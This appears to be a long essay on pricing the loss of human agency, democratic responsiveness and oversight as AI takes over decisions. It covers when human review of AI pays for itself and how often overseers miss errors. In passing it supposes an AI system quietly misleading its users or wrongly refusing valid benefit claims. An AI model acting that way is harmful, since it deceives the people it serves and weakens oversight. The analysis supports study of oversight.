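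Economists can convert satisfaction into money by dividing a right's effect on satisfaction by the effect of each extra pound of income. Suppose stronger referendum rights raise satisfaction by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, and an extra £10,000 a year does the same. The rights are then worth £10,000 a year. If the extra £10,000 actually raises satisfaction by only 0.05 points, the rights are worth £20,000 a year. Frey and Stutzer found that income had only a small effect on satisfaction, so a slight error in measuring that effect would cause a large error in the price.

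Direct democracy may not increase life satisfaction, in which case there would be no such benefit to convert into money. Dorn, Fischer, Kirchgässner and colleagues (2008) examined newer Swiss data and found no robust link between the two after accounting for cultural differences between language regions. Direct democracy is weaker in the French- and Italian-speaking cantons than in most German-speaking ones, and people who speak different languages may answer questions about satisfaction differently. With only 26 cantons, it is difficult to separate the effect of political rights from that of language and history.

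### Elections without influence

If a government accepted the survey prices, any of them would justify spending a great deal to protect elections. At the Basel Committee's discount rate, a permanent loss worth 125% of income a year is equivalent to about 26 years of income today. A rule that cut the annual chance of losing elections by one percentage point would therefore be worth 26% of average income each year, compared with about 1% of GDP for the first extra point of bank capital. Even at the Chinese price, the lowest in the table, the benefit would be more than 5% of income. Someone would still have to show that the rule had any effect on the probability.

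Under gradual disempowerment, however, elections continue but matter less. How much of the survey price applies depends on what respondents valued about elections. If Americans valued them only as a guarantee that the government would respond to them, and the government became half as responsive, the loss might be about half of 125%, or roughly 63% of average income. If they valued only the right to cast a vote, the loss would be zero. Adserà and colleagues think their respondents valued elections mainly as a way to secure rights and hold governments to account, because the survey described income, health care and safety separately. They accept that some people may also have seen elections as a way to protect those other benefits.

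Pricing parts of democracy separately comes closer to valuing a partial loss of it. In 2024, researchers used the same survey method with about 12,900 people in Britain, Hungary, Israel, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. Alongside elections and personal income, they varied whether the government censored critical media, restricted opposition protests, ignored court rulings, bypassed parliament or bent the law to deal with urgent problems. The price of free and fair elections ranged from 60% of average income in Portugal to 197% in Sweden, and was 71% in Britain. The prices of the other principles were much lower. Israelis would have given up parliamentary oversight for 13% of average income, compared with 90% for elections. In most of the countries, an income increase of about 35% was enough to make up for losing any one of these other principles.

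In every country, the five together were worth more than elections. In Sweden, incomes would have had to rise by about 500% for a majority to accept a country without any of them. A government that removed them one at a time might therefore meet little resistance at each step, even though most people would have rejected losing all five at once.

Adding up the separate prices could still understate the harm. Courts, parliament and a free press can partly stand in for one another, much as bank capital and liquidity do, so losing one may do little damage while the others work, but losing the last may do a great deal. The method ignores this, because it assumes that losing independent courts does people the same harm whether or not parliament can still restrain the government. A single average price for each institution would be too high for the first loss and too low for the last.

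These surveys still describe a government that openly breaks a rule, by censoring a newspaper or defying a judge, but a government might become less responsive without breaking any. Researchers could instead tell respondents that the government follows majority opinion on, say, seven issues out of ten in one country and four in another, with free elections in both. They could also vary whether officials or AI systems make the decisions. The answers would give a price for democratic responsiveness itself, and would show whether that price depends on how much responsiveness people lose or, as with the birds, stays much the same whatever the amount.

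## Can oversight be valued by the mistakes it lets people correct?

The loss of oversight is the easiest of the three losses to include in a cost-benefit calculation. People want to be able to check and stop a system largely because it might make mistakes, and many mistakes already have a price.

From October 2027, for example, a state will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, if its over- and underpayments reach 6% of the benefits it issues. Some states could owe more than a billion dollars a year. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated ways for experienced staff to check claims before the money goes out. Staff could search the claims that a statistical model ranks as riskiest, with or without an AI system that reads every file and flags specific problems, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In the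 simulation, using the risk ranking alone cost about seven times as much as combining it with AI flags.

That result depends on assumptions about how well the checks work. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer who spends five minutes on a flag corrects a real error 80% of the time, while a ten-minute search of one part of a file succeeds 50% of the time. The advantage held across a wide range of other assumptions, but nobody has yet tested the system on real claims. Caseworkers and applicants made the mistakes here, but the same arithmetic would apply if AI made the decisions and people checked them.

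### The value of keeping a choice open

Catching a mistake matters most when it would otherwise be permanent. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in the same year, studied decisions about land and showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues keeping a choice open when one of the options is irreversible. The amount it leaves out is called the option value.

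Suppose a government could clear a forest for farmland worth 120. If it keeps the forest, research will eventually show that the forest is worth either 200, perhaps because it contains a medicinal plant, or only 20. At even odds, keeping it permanently is worth 110 on average, so an ordinary analysis favours clearing it. But the government could wait for the research, then keep the forest if it is worth 200 and clear it if it is worth 20. The farmland would by then be worth only 100, because a few harvests would have been missed. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 on average, which is 30 more than clearing the forest now.

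According to the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a guide for governments, waiting has this extra value only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and the delay brings new information. If no research could establish what the forest was worth, the government would gain nothing by waiting for more research.

Irreversibility is a matter of degree. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. In practice, the cost of going back is what matters. A benefits office that hands its decisions to AI could rehire its officials a month later at modest expense, but after 20 years there might be nobody left who knew how to do the job.

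Waiting also causes harm, some of it irreversible. A hospital that delays using a good diagnostic system will miss illnesses the system would have found. Oversight avoids part of this dilemma because the hospital can use the system and learn about it while staff can still stop it.

Option value may still matter less than the lack of a price for human influence. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but affected the result much less than how the researchers valued the forests' ordinary benefits. Similarly, a government that learns more about AI needs some idea of what the lost influence was worth to decide whether to reverse course.

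### When oversight pays for itself

Suppose a government can permanently hand a set of decisions to AI. Delegation has an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of losing 200, so its expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40.

If overseers always spot the bad case early enough to cut the loss from 200 to 20, delegation is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76. That is 36 more than without oversight, so oversight is easily worthwhile if it costs 15.

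If the overseers catch only 40% of bad cases, they add 40% of 36, or 14.4, which is slightly less than they cost. The break-even point is:

detection rate needed = cost of oversight ÷ (chance of a bad case × loss avoided by catching it) = 15 ÷ (0.2 × 180) ≈ 42%

The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption changed | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Oversight costs 5 instead of 15 | 14% |
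| The chance of a bad case is 10% instead of 20% | 83% |
| Overseers also wrongly stop 10% of good cases, losing the gain of 100 each time | 64% |

When the stakes are higher, oversight can look worthwhile even if the government would do better not to delegate at all. If the bad case loses 2,000 instead of 200, overseers cover their cost by catching just 4% of bad cases. But delegation without oversight would now lose 320 on average, so overseers would have to catch about 85% of bad cases for supervised delegation to be better than refusing to delegate.

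An office can do fairly well at every stage of oversight and still only just reach the 42% rate it needs to break even. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) explains that oversight works only if errors are detectable, overseers can identify them, and there is an effective way to intervene. Suppose 80% of an AI system's errors leave some trace in the file, staff notice 70% of those, and they can act in time to stop 75% of the ones they notice. The office then stops 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 42% of all errors.

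### How often people catch mistakes

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that code could pass the checks and still be wrong, yet they found and fixed only 28 of 71 such mistakes (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager therefore could not find the missed errors by asking overseers how sure they were.

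Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. The share fixed across all participants rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier work turned out. Feedback may have made them more careful, or they may have improved with practice.

Participants' vigilance seems to have faded quickly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the result suggests a problem for oversight, because overseers of a reliable AI system see long runs of correct work.

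Bad advice can also lead experts into mistakes they would not have made on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced ones from 80% to 20%. The researchers planted the errors, so the results show how doctors respond to bad advice but not how often a real product would give it.

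Other medical results are milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue samples, or about 7%. In another 29, they corrected a mistake after good advice. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't show how often the experts resisted bad advice.

Some errors may be almost impossible to spot by checking one case at a time. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one. Each rejection might look reasonable on its own, but an analyst comparing thousands of decisions would have a better chance of seeing the discrimination.

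Overseers who detect few errors can still be useful. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person working with a team of AI agents on three experiments. The person detected 12% of the agents' errors in two experiments and 26% in the third, and the agents found many errors themselves. But the person noticed that the measurements had drifted towards one structure in the material, which led the agents to find and correct a bias in how they were collecting data. Catching one problem like that could matter more than catching dozens of small ones. The detection rate in the formula should therefore be the share of avoidable damage that overseers prevent, which researchers rarely measure.

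Overseers may also add little to a system that performs better than they do. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial from the same year in which doctors diagnosed patients better with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. If that holds elsewhere, human review would be worth its cost only if it caught rare and serious errors.

A government has no general detection rate to use in its own calculation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's tendency to over-rely on automated advice varies with the task, the interface design and who is accountable for the result. A benefits office would have to measure the rate among its own staff, for example by planting known errors in their work.

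### When oversight makes a bad system look safe

Governments often skip that measurement. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for human oversight, and concluded that they assume, without testing, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overruled algorithms that assess defendants, they often did so to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. They also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

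Green's deeper objection is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes officials comfortable using systems they would otherwise reject. In the worked example, suppose the bad case would lose 2,000 and a government assumes that its overseers will catch it every time. The government then expects supervised delegation to be worth 61 after paying for the oversight. If the overseers actually catch 40% of bad cases, delegation loses about 177 on average. The government would have been better off not delegating, and it delegated only because it overestimated the detection rate.

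Oversight can also shift blame onto the overseers. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match, and the companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the officers. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use such a system bear more responsibility than those who failed to correct it.

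Green accepts that oversight can work. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect, and asking people to make their own decision before they see the algorithm's advice can help. Green proposes that before using a particular system, an agency should have to show evidence that its staff can oversee it, and win public approval. The formula would then use a measured detection rate instead of an assumed one. Most experiments since then have strengthened the case for this proposal.

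### Handing over fewer decisions at first

If overseers miss many mistakes, a society can also limit the damage by delegating less until it knows more. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each industry can switch to a new technology that grows more productive faster than the old one but might prove disastrous. An industry should switch only when:

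extra output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if stuck

Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so more industries should switch to the technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the technology has a 20% chance of proving disastrous. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to happen. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8%.

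The model assumes that half of the industries using the technology could not switch back if it proved harmful, and that the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. If the technology grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. At 3.8%, it takes almost 60. A faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly because it would do more damage if it went wrong. Faster growth also makes future output matter more relative to today's, so a short delay loses proportionately less. Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

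This pattern depends on the damage being large. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt faster, although adoption should still be gradual. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast no matter how much they use the technology. If they can learn only by using it, or if regulation can prevent its misuse, faster adoption may be better.

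Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a case in which using an AI system does reveal information about it. A regulator either lets a developer release the system to everyone or requires a test on a limited number of users. After the test, the regulator approves the system or withdraws it. Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 resembled the test stage, though it was voluntary.

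Developers in this model are more optimistic than the public about the harm their systems will do, and taxes are unreliable because the regulator can't observe how optimistic they are. A developer who expects no harm won't be deterred by a tax charged afterwards. A tax charged in advance would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, who would therefore pretend to be pessimistic. Limiting the number of users works whatever the developer believes.

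The conclusion depends partly on judging the outcome by the public's beliefs, which treats the developer's optimism as a mistake. If the public and developers held the same beliefs, charging developers for the harm they caused would work just as well, provided they could pay. In a different model by the economist Joshua Gans, liability after the fact outperforms advance restrictions in many situations. There is also no case for a limited test if even a small release is irreversible. The regulator would then have to decide at the start and allow only systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm.

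Neither model fits gradual disempowerment well, because both measure harm in units of output and rely on that harm becoming visible. Twenty years without visible harm are reassuring if the danger is a sudden disaster, but a slow loss of influence could be well under way by then without anyone noticing. A trial in one town could show that an AI system was refusing valid benefit claims, but not how a government would behave once it no longer needed most people's work.

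### If mistakes become rare

In this calculation, oversight becomes less valuable as AI improves. If the chance of a bad case drops from 20% to 2%, even perfect overseers add only 0.02 × 180 = 3.6, much less than the 15 they cost, so the government should dismiss them. Each office that dismissed its overseers could be making a sensible decision, which is the pattern Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

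Option value partly answers the question. People who stop doing a job lose the skill to check it, so dismissing the overseers may be irreversible. The government should therefore count the later damage they might have prevented as a cost of dismissing them, including damage from future systems that turn out to be less reliable. That could justify keeping some overseers, but the justification would still rest only on mistakes whose harm can be priced.

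The calculation leaves out the value of being in charge for its own sake. Participants in the Zurich experiment gave up money to stay in charge. If an AI system always paid a family the right benefits, and no official could question or overrule it, the calculation would record the family's loss as zero.

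## Should willingness to pay decide what agency and self-government are worth?

An economist could price that family's loss by asking what they would pay to keep an official who can overrule the system. Even if the family truthfully answers £40 a year, that figure might be a poor basis for a decision. It will be low if the family has little money, and it may fall once they get used to the system. Some philosophers and lawyers also think that no sum of money describes what the family would lose.

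### Can money measure these losses at all?

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that people should value different things in different ways, not just to different degrees. People can value a car for its usefulness and swap it for a better one, but they owe other people respect, which does not depend on usefulness or allow such swaps.

Bayefsky (2014), in *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, makes a similar case about human dignity, which a 2011 executive order allowed US agencies to consider when they assess a rule. Bayefsky supports this but thinks agencies should not put a price on dignity. One practical reason is that dignity is hard to separate from other benefits. When an agency assessed a rule on accessible toilets, it listed safety, independence and freedom from humiliation together. Even if it knew what disabled people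 would pay for such a toilet, it could not tell how much of that sum was for dignity.

This difficulty may be smaller for agency than for dignity. The Zurich experiment separated the value of making a decision from the value of its result, though only for small sums.

Bayefsky's main objection to pricing dignity is that a price is the wrong kind of value for it, even if the price could be isolated. In the same way, telling a mother in the street that her child is worth no more than $8 million would insult her, and a higher figure would hardly help. Officials might also use a price in a setting where it does not belong, for example by applying a price for accessible toilets to the prevention of rape in prisons.

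The usual reply, which Posner and Weyl made about bank capital, is that governments trade such things against money whether or not they calculate. Suppose a government spends £5 million a year on having officials review benefit claims but refuses to spend another £10 million on a second review. Whatever ministers believe about dignity, they have treated the first review as worth at least £5 million and the second as worth less than £10 million. The legal scholar Arden Rowell, whom Bayefsky discusses, adds that parents spend money on their children's safety without thinking that money could replace a child. Their willingness to pay measures part of the value, and Rowell fears that an agency with no figure will act as if the value were zero.

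The law professors Matthew Adler and Eric Posner defend cost-benefit analysis on similar grounds. They treat money as a scale for measuring effects on people's well-being, according to *Regulatory tool*, a review of their 2006 book in Issues in Science and Technology. In *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1999), they also value the method because it restrains agencies that might otherwise choose projects badly.

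Bayefsky answers that refusing to price something is different from refusing to spend money on it. An agency can describe in words how a rule affects people's dignity and then judge whether that effect justifies the cost. If it decides the cost is too high, it can still acknowledge that people have lost something important. Putting a price on dignity hides this loss, because it suggests that nothing more is owed once the price is paid, as when someone buys a car.

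Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, argues that cost-benefit analysis helps answer the "obvious question" of what to do, but not the "tragic question" of whether every available option involves a serious wrong. Suppose a benefits office can either pay hungry families quickly using an AI system that nobody can overrule, or keep its officials and pay some families too late. Cost-benefit analysis would only show which option is better. Acknowledging that both options wrong people matters because it gives a reason to redesign the office so that it no longer faces the choice, perhaps by making emergency payments while an official reviews the claim.

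The budget argument is right that every decision implies a price, but that price is a result of the decision and so can't guide it. If the government's decision implies that the first review is worth £5 million or more, we still don't know whether that valuation is right. Implied prices are more useful for finding inconsistencies. A government that spends £5 million on human review of benefit claims but refuses £1 million for equally useful review of immigration cases should have to explain the difference.

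Leaving dignity unpriced also gives officials more discretion. Posner, in *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky*, observes that the 2011 order implicitly lets agencies issue rules that fail a formal cost-benefit test. Marisam (2014), in *Virtue Analysis*, worries that each administration could pick whichever values suit it, since nobody has settled which ones count. By then, agencies had used dignity only as a benefit of regulation, although a rule can damage it too. For example, requiring a human official to handle every benefit claim would give applicants someone who could answer to them, but would also make them describe an illness or a violent partner to a stranger. Marisam considers letting opposing effects on dignity cancel out, which would limit manipulation but would ignore dignity in the cases where it was most at stake.

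This objection mostly does not apply to the bank calculation, which measured both the costs and the benefits of capital rules in terms of economic output. It applies only to the harms the calculation left out, such as minorities losing rights after a crisis.

### Why a poorer population would get a lower price

Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have. In *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare*, Sunstein (2007) imagines a rich man who already has a good television and would pay $1,000 for a new one, and a poor man who has none and would pay only $75, though he might enjoy it far more.

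Sunstein's examples are about televisions, water bills and workplaces, but the same reasoning has a troubling consequence when applied to AI. Suppose a country produces £1,000 billion a year, of which ordinary citizens receive £600 billion and the owners of AI companies receive the rest. Replacing human officials with AI would earn the owners an extra 2% of national output, or £20 billion. Citizens would give up 5% of their income, or £30 billion, to keep the officials.

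| £ billion a year | National output | Citizens' income | What citizens would pay to keep officials | Owners' gain from replacing them | Net benefit of keeping officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 600 | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| Citizens' income halves | 1,000 | 300 | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| Output doubles, citizens' income stays the same | 2,000 | 600 | 30 | 40 | −10 |

Citizens want to keep the officials just as much in every row, since they would always give up 5% of their income to do so, and in the last row they are no poorer than before. The result changes because their share of national income has fallen, and on these assumptions the officials lose whenever that share is below 40%. Willingness to pay could fall more steeply than this, because people who struggle to buy food may not be able to spare 5%.

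If replacing officials with AI lowers wages, each replacement that passes the cost-benefit test reduces what citizens can pay to prevent the next one.

Sunstein defends willingness to pay when the people who benefit from a rule also pay for it. After US states introduced compulsory insurance for workplace injuries, the wages of non-unionised workers fell by almost exactly the value of the insurance. Forcing poor workers to pay more for protection than they willingly would makes them worse off by their own judgement. If they have too little money, the remedy is to give them more. By this argument, the second row of the table would be correct if citizens had to pay for the officials through their taxes, since they might sensibly prefer to spend the money on rent.

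The defence fails when somebody else pays. Suppose a worker who uses a wheelchair would pay $100 to have a sink lowered, and the work would cost the employer $200. Lowering it fails a cost-benefit test, but the worker may gain much more in well-being than the employer loses. California's air pollution rules improved the air most in the poorest neighbourhoods, while people buying new cars bore much of the cost. In the table, the owners bear the cost of keeping officials, so we can't conclude from citizens' low bids that the owners' gain matters more.

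An analyst can correct for this by giving more weight to money that goes to poorer people. If a pound is worth twice as much to someone whose income has halved, the £15 billion in the second row counts as £30 billion, and the officials stay. Adler and Posner (2000), in *Implementing Cost-Benefit Analysis When Preferences Are Distorted*, accept that agencies should sometimes treat people differently according to their wealth. *Right Numeraire or the Just Weights* also favours weighting over replacing money with another unit, such as years of healthy life. Simply adding up what people would pay, in any unit, can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Somebody still has to choose the weights, but counting every pound equally is also a choice of weights, and stating them openly lets others dispute them.

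The bank calculation has this problem too. It counted £1 billion of lost output the same whether shareholders or redundant workers lost it, and it counted a cleaner's lost job for less than a banker's because the cleaner earned less. Weights could correct this without changing the rest of the method. They might strengthen or weaken the case for more capital, depending on who loses most in a crisis and who pays for more expensive credit.

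### Why asking about compensation does not settle it

Asking people how much money they would accept to give up control, instead of how much they would pay to keep it, stops poverty from lowering the valuation. But the amounts people would accept can be far higher than the amounts they would pay, even when everyone has enough money.

Sunstein asked about 35 Harvard law students what they would pay each year to cut their cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 600,000. The median answer was $50. When he asked the same number of students what they would need to be paid to accept the opposite change, the median was $100. Most law students could probably afford another $50, so the gap seems to come from treating the current level of risk as something they owned.

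The experiment also gives reason to doubt the amounts themselves. Sunstein's article treats the change in risk as 1 in 100,000, which makes the students' answers equivalent to $5 million and $10 million per life saved. But the difference between 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 600,000 is only 1 in 3 million, so the answers imply $150 million and $300 million. The students probably weren't thinking closely about how small the risk was.

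Because there is no upper limit on the compensation a person can demand, one person's answer can decide the result. Suppose 999 people would accept £1,000 each to give up control of a decision, and one asks for £100 million. The average is then about £101,000. If the last person would refuse any sum, there is no average, and one person can block every change. The median is £1,000 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect how strongly that person objects.

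The choice of question also depends on who is in control. Before a handover, an analyst would ask what citizens would accept for giving up control, but afterwards the analyst might ask what they would pay to get it back. Suppose citizens would demand £60 billion a year to hand over a set of decisions but could pay only £15 billion a year to recover them, and AI control is worth £20 billion a year to the AI's owners. An assessment before the handover would favour human control and one afterwards would favour AI control, even though nobody's wishes had changed. If the handover happened without an assessment, a later one would tend to favour leaving AI in control.

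### What happens when people get used to delegation

People's wishes may also change to fit what is available. The political theorist Jon Elster called such wishes adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour. The economist Amartya Sen made a related point about poverty: people who have always had very little may learn to want little, so their contentment is weak evidence that they have enough.

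The low survey price of elections in China may be one example, and surveys about AI could go wrong in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people would each demand £8,000 a year to let AI systems run their affairs. The systems take over anyway, and ten years later these people have lost the habit of deciding and would demand only £1,000. The assessed loss would have fallen from £8 million a year to £1 million.

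Economists also have a technical reason to worry. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares preferences that depend on the economy to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it is measuring. But he argues that cost-benefit analysis can survive if preferences adapt so that people resist a change beforehand and resist its reversal afterward.

Someone who does their own accounts might need £500 to hand them over and, once used to having help, £500 to go back. If they accept £600 to hand the accounts over, they will still prefer that choice after getting used to it. Someone who always wants whatever they don't have might pay £100 to hand the accounts over and another £100 to take them back. They would end up where they started but £200 poorer, though each step looked like an improvement. Von Weizsäcker proves, under certain assumptions, that such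 circles cannot occur when preferences are adaptive, meaning that people come to favour what they already have. He takes the long success of Western economies as evidence that people's preferences are adaptive.

This is a good reply if people agree to each change before it happens, but much less reassuring if they don't. Von Weizsäcker welcomes entrepreneurs who introduce products that most people would have rejected in advance but later come to prefer. That may be harmless for a new kind of phone, but in government it would mean that a handover to AI that most citizens opposed could count as an improvement once they stopped objecting. In later work, von Weizsäcker accepts that the method keeps a bias towards the status quo. This bias would protect human control before a handover and AI control just as strongly after one.

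People who report little loss may also be right. A driver who resisted satellite navigation and now relies on it has probably learned something. Sharma and colleagues do not count a lost skill as disempowering if people can still understand their situation and act on their values without it. They also suggest that users may rate potentially disempowering conversations highly because of a lasting human wish to defer to others.

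Analysts also cannot simply trust the answers people gave at the start. Sunstein describes how badly people predict what will make them happy, citing a wealthy New Yorker who would pay $1 million for a summer house in Colorado and then hardly use it. Similarly, the £1,000 could be too low, but the £8,000 could also be too high, because someone who has never delegated a decision may overestimate how much they would miss making it.

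Adler and Posner propose that agencies work out what people would want if they were well informed and had not adapted. Someone then has to decide which wishes are genuine. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Elster raised this difficulty about von Weizsäcker's earlier work, asking whose point of view should count when preferences change and how to avoid paternalism. The difficulty is worse if the agency relies on AI to reconstruct what citizens would have wanted, because citizens would then also lose control over how their disempowerment is measured.

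*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* sets a more practical standard. The more power a system has to shape what people want, the less their use of it counts in its favor, and the more other evidence its defenders should need. The paper's tests include whether people still approve on reflection, can challenge the system and can go back to managing without it. A government could apply this by letting some long-term users make the decisions themselves for a few months, with help relearning how, and then asking which arrangement they preferred. If most chose to return to the AI system, adaptation would be a less convincing explanation for the low price they put on deciding for themselves.

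The bank calculation had no equivalent problem. People may get used to lower incomes after a crisis, but statisticians can still measure the lost output.

### Do people want different things as citizens?

A person can hold conflicting preferences. In *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*, Sagoff (1981) says that he speeds but wants the police to enforce speed limits, and that he loves his car but votes for candidates who would tax petrol to pay for buses. He argues that people act as consumers to get what they want for themselves and as citizens to get what they think is right for the community. Willingness to pay measures their preferences as consumers but not their judgments as citizens.

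The same split could easily appear with AI. A patient might use a chatbot instead of waiting for a doctor and still vote to keep doctors in charge of the hospital. How often people use AI would then be a poor guide to how much of public life they want it to run.

Sagoff argues, more fundamentally, that a political opinion is a claim that can be right or wrong. No amount of money makes three the square root of six, and white citizens' willingness to pay for racial segregation did not make segregation any better. He describes a meeting in Lewiston, New York, where parents living near buried radioactive waste wanted to know why they had to bear the danger. Officials told them that smokers took bigger risks, but this comparison was not the justification they had asked for. A family refused benefits by an AI system might also want a reason, which compensation would not provide.

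Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis*, reply that the calculation can include moral concerns. If people are worse off when others suffer, for example when animals are treated cruelly, their willingness to pay can measure that loss, and agencies should count it. They concede that this loss is not the main reason to protect moral values. Preventing cruelty matters mostly because of what happens to the animals, so the calculation would count the distress of people who know about the cruelty but miss most of the wrong. For AI, it would likewise count citizens' distress at losing control but not whether the loss was unjust.

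Sagoff prefers to settle such matters by legislative debate and a vote. He still wants legislators to consider costs, and thinks basing policy only on an ideal of safety is as foolish as reducing it to accounting. Voting gives someone who cares a little the same influence as someone who cares a great deal, and it lets a majority vote away a minority's protection. But every citizen has one vote, whereas an unweighted sum of willingness to pay could give a billionaire more influence than a whole town over whether the town keeps its elections.

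Self-government is also a shared good, which makes it easy to add up the wrong prices. Suppose each of a town's 1,000 voters would sell their vote for £50, because a single vote almost never decides an election. The total is £50,000. But each might demand £5,000 to live in a town with no elections, which comes to £5 million. Economists know how to value shared goods such as clean air, and would ask what people would accept to lose elections altogether. The mistake is more likely when the loss is gradual. An assessment of one AI adviser might include only what each user would pay to keep making a decision personally, and leave out how the town changes when everyone delegates.

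This problem barely affects the bank calculation, because one firm's lost output can be added to another's, and the economic models already include effects that spread between firms. The difference between what people value as citizens and what they value as consumers does affect it. Voters might object to rescuing reckless bankers even if the rescue saved output, and the 2010 formula did not account for that objection.

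The second question still leaves the problem of who may answer it. Suppose every adult in the town accepts £5,000 to end elections permanently. People born later would have no elections either, though no one had asked or paid them. A vote to abolish elections would also bind them, whereas they could reverse most other votes as long as elections continued.

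## What happens to harms without a price in official assessments?

Governments have already had to assess AI rules without an agreed price for agency, democratic responsiveness or oversight. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), for example, compares three ways of regulating AI with doing nothing. Under option 1, existing regulators would follow a set of principles without any legal duty to. Under option 2, Parliament would require them to take account of the principles, and a central team would support them. Under option 3, a single AI regulator could ban some systems and impose strict duties on others, much as the EU was planning.

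| Over ten years, £ million | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetised costs | 203 | 387 | 7,567 |
| Monetised benefits | 36 | 36 | 57 |
| Net total | −168 | −351 | −7,510 |
| Reduction in AI risks and harms | Low | Medium | High |

Every option has a negative monetary total, so on those figures alone the government should have done nothing. The department still preferred option 2. It also judged that option 3 would bring consumers the greatest benefits, although option 3's total was more than 20 times worse than option 2's.

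### What the department could price

The only benefit in the totals is extra profit for AI companies. The department reasoned that better regulation would make people trust AI slightly more and therefore buy more of it. Nearly all of the benefit of option 2 in 2023 came from this calculation:

extra profit = rise in trust × share of perceived risk affected × effect on buying × AI sales × profit margin = 0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11.2 billion × 10% ≈ £2.7 million

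The rise in trust is 0.05 points on a five-point scale, based on experts' estimates. The 0.12 comes from research on online shopping. The department gave both numbers its lowest confidence rating, and when it tried higher and lower values, the ten-year benefit ranged from £4 million to £122 million.

In this calculation, protecting people from harm counts as a benefit only if it increases sales. A rule that stopped a popular system from quietly misleading its users would add no benefit unless customers noticed and trusted AI more as a result.

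The cost estimates were also weak. The department took a compliance cost of about £37,000 per high-risk system from a study for the EU and multiplied it by the number of systems it thought the rules would cover. It assumed that 40% of the roughly 430,000 British businesses using AI would have to act under option 3, but said it had "no evidence to support this estimate". It also assumed that 8% of systems were high-risk. In a survey, a third of companies thought their systems might be, and using that share raises the net cost of option 3 to £21.9 billion.

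Poor evidence alone did not stop the department from using a number. Staff are paid for the time they spend on compliance, so an assessment can convert even a guess about the hours into pounds. The department left out the harms because they were varied, depended on context, were often not financial and mostly had no published monetary estimates.

The department did attempt one example estimate. A 2018 study put the cost of workplace discrimination to the British economy at £127 billion. If AI caused 1% of that and regulation prevented a tenth of AI's share, the benefit would be £127 million, which the department rounded to about £100 million. It did not add this to the totals. The original study was no longer available online, so the department could not tell what period the £127 billion covered.

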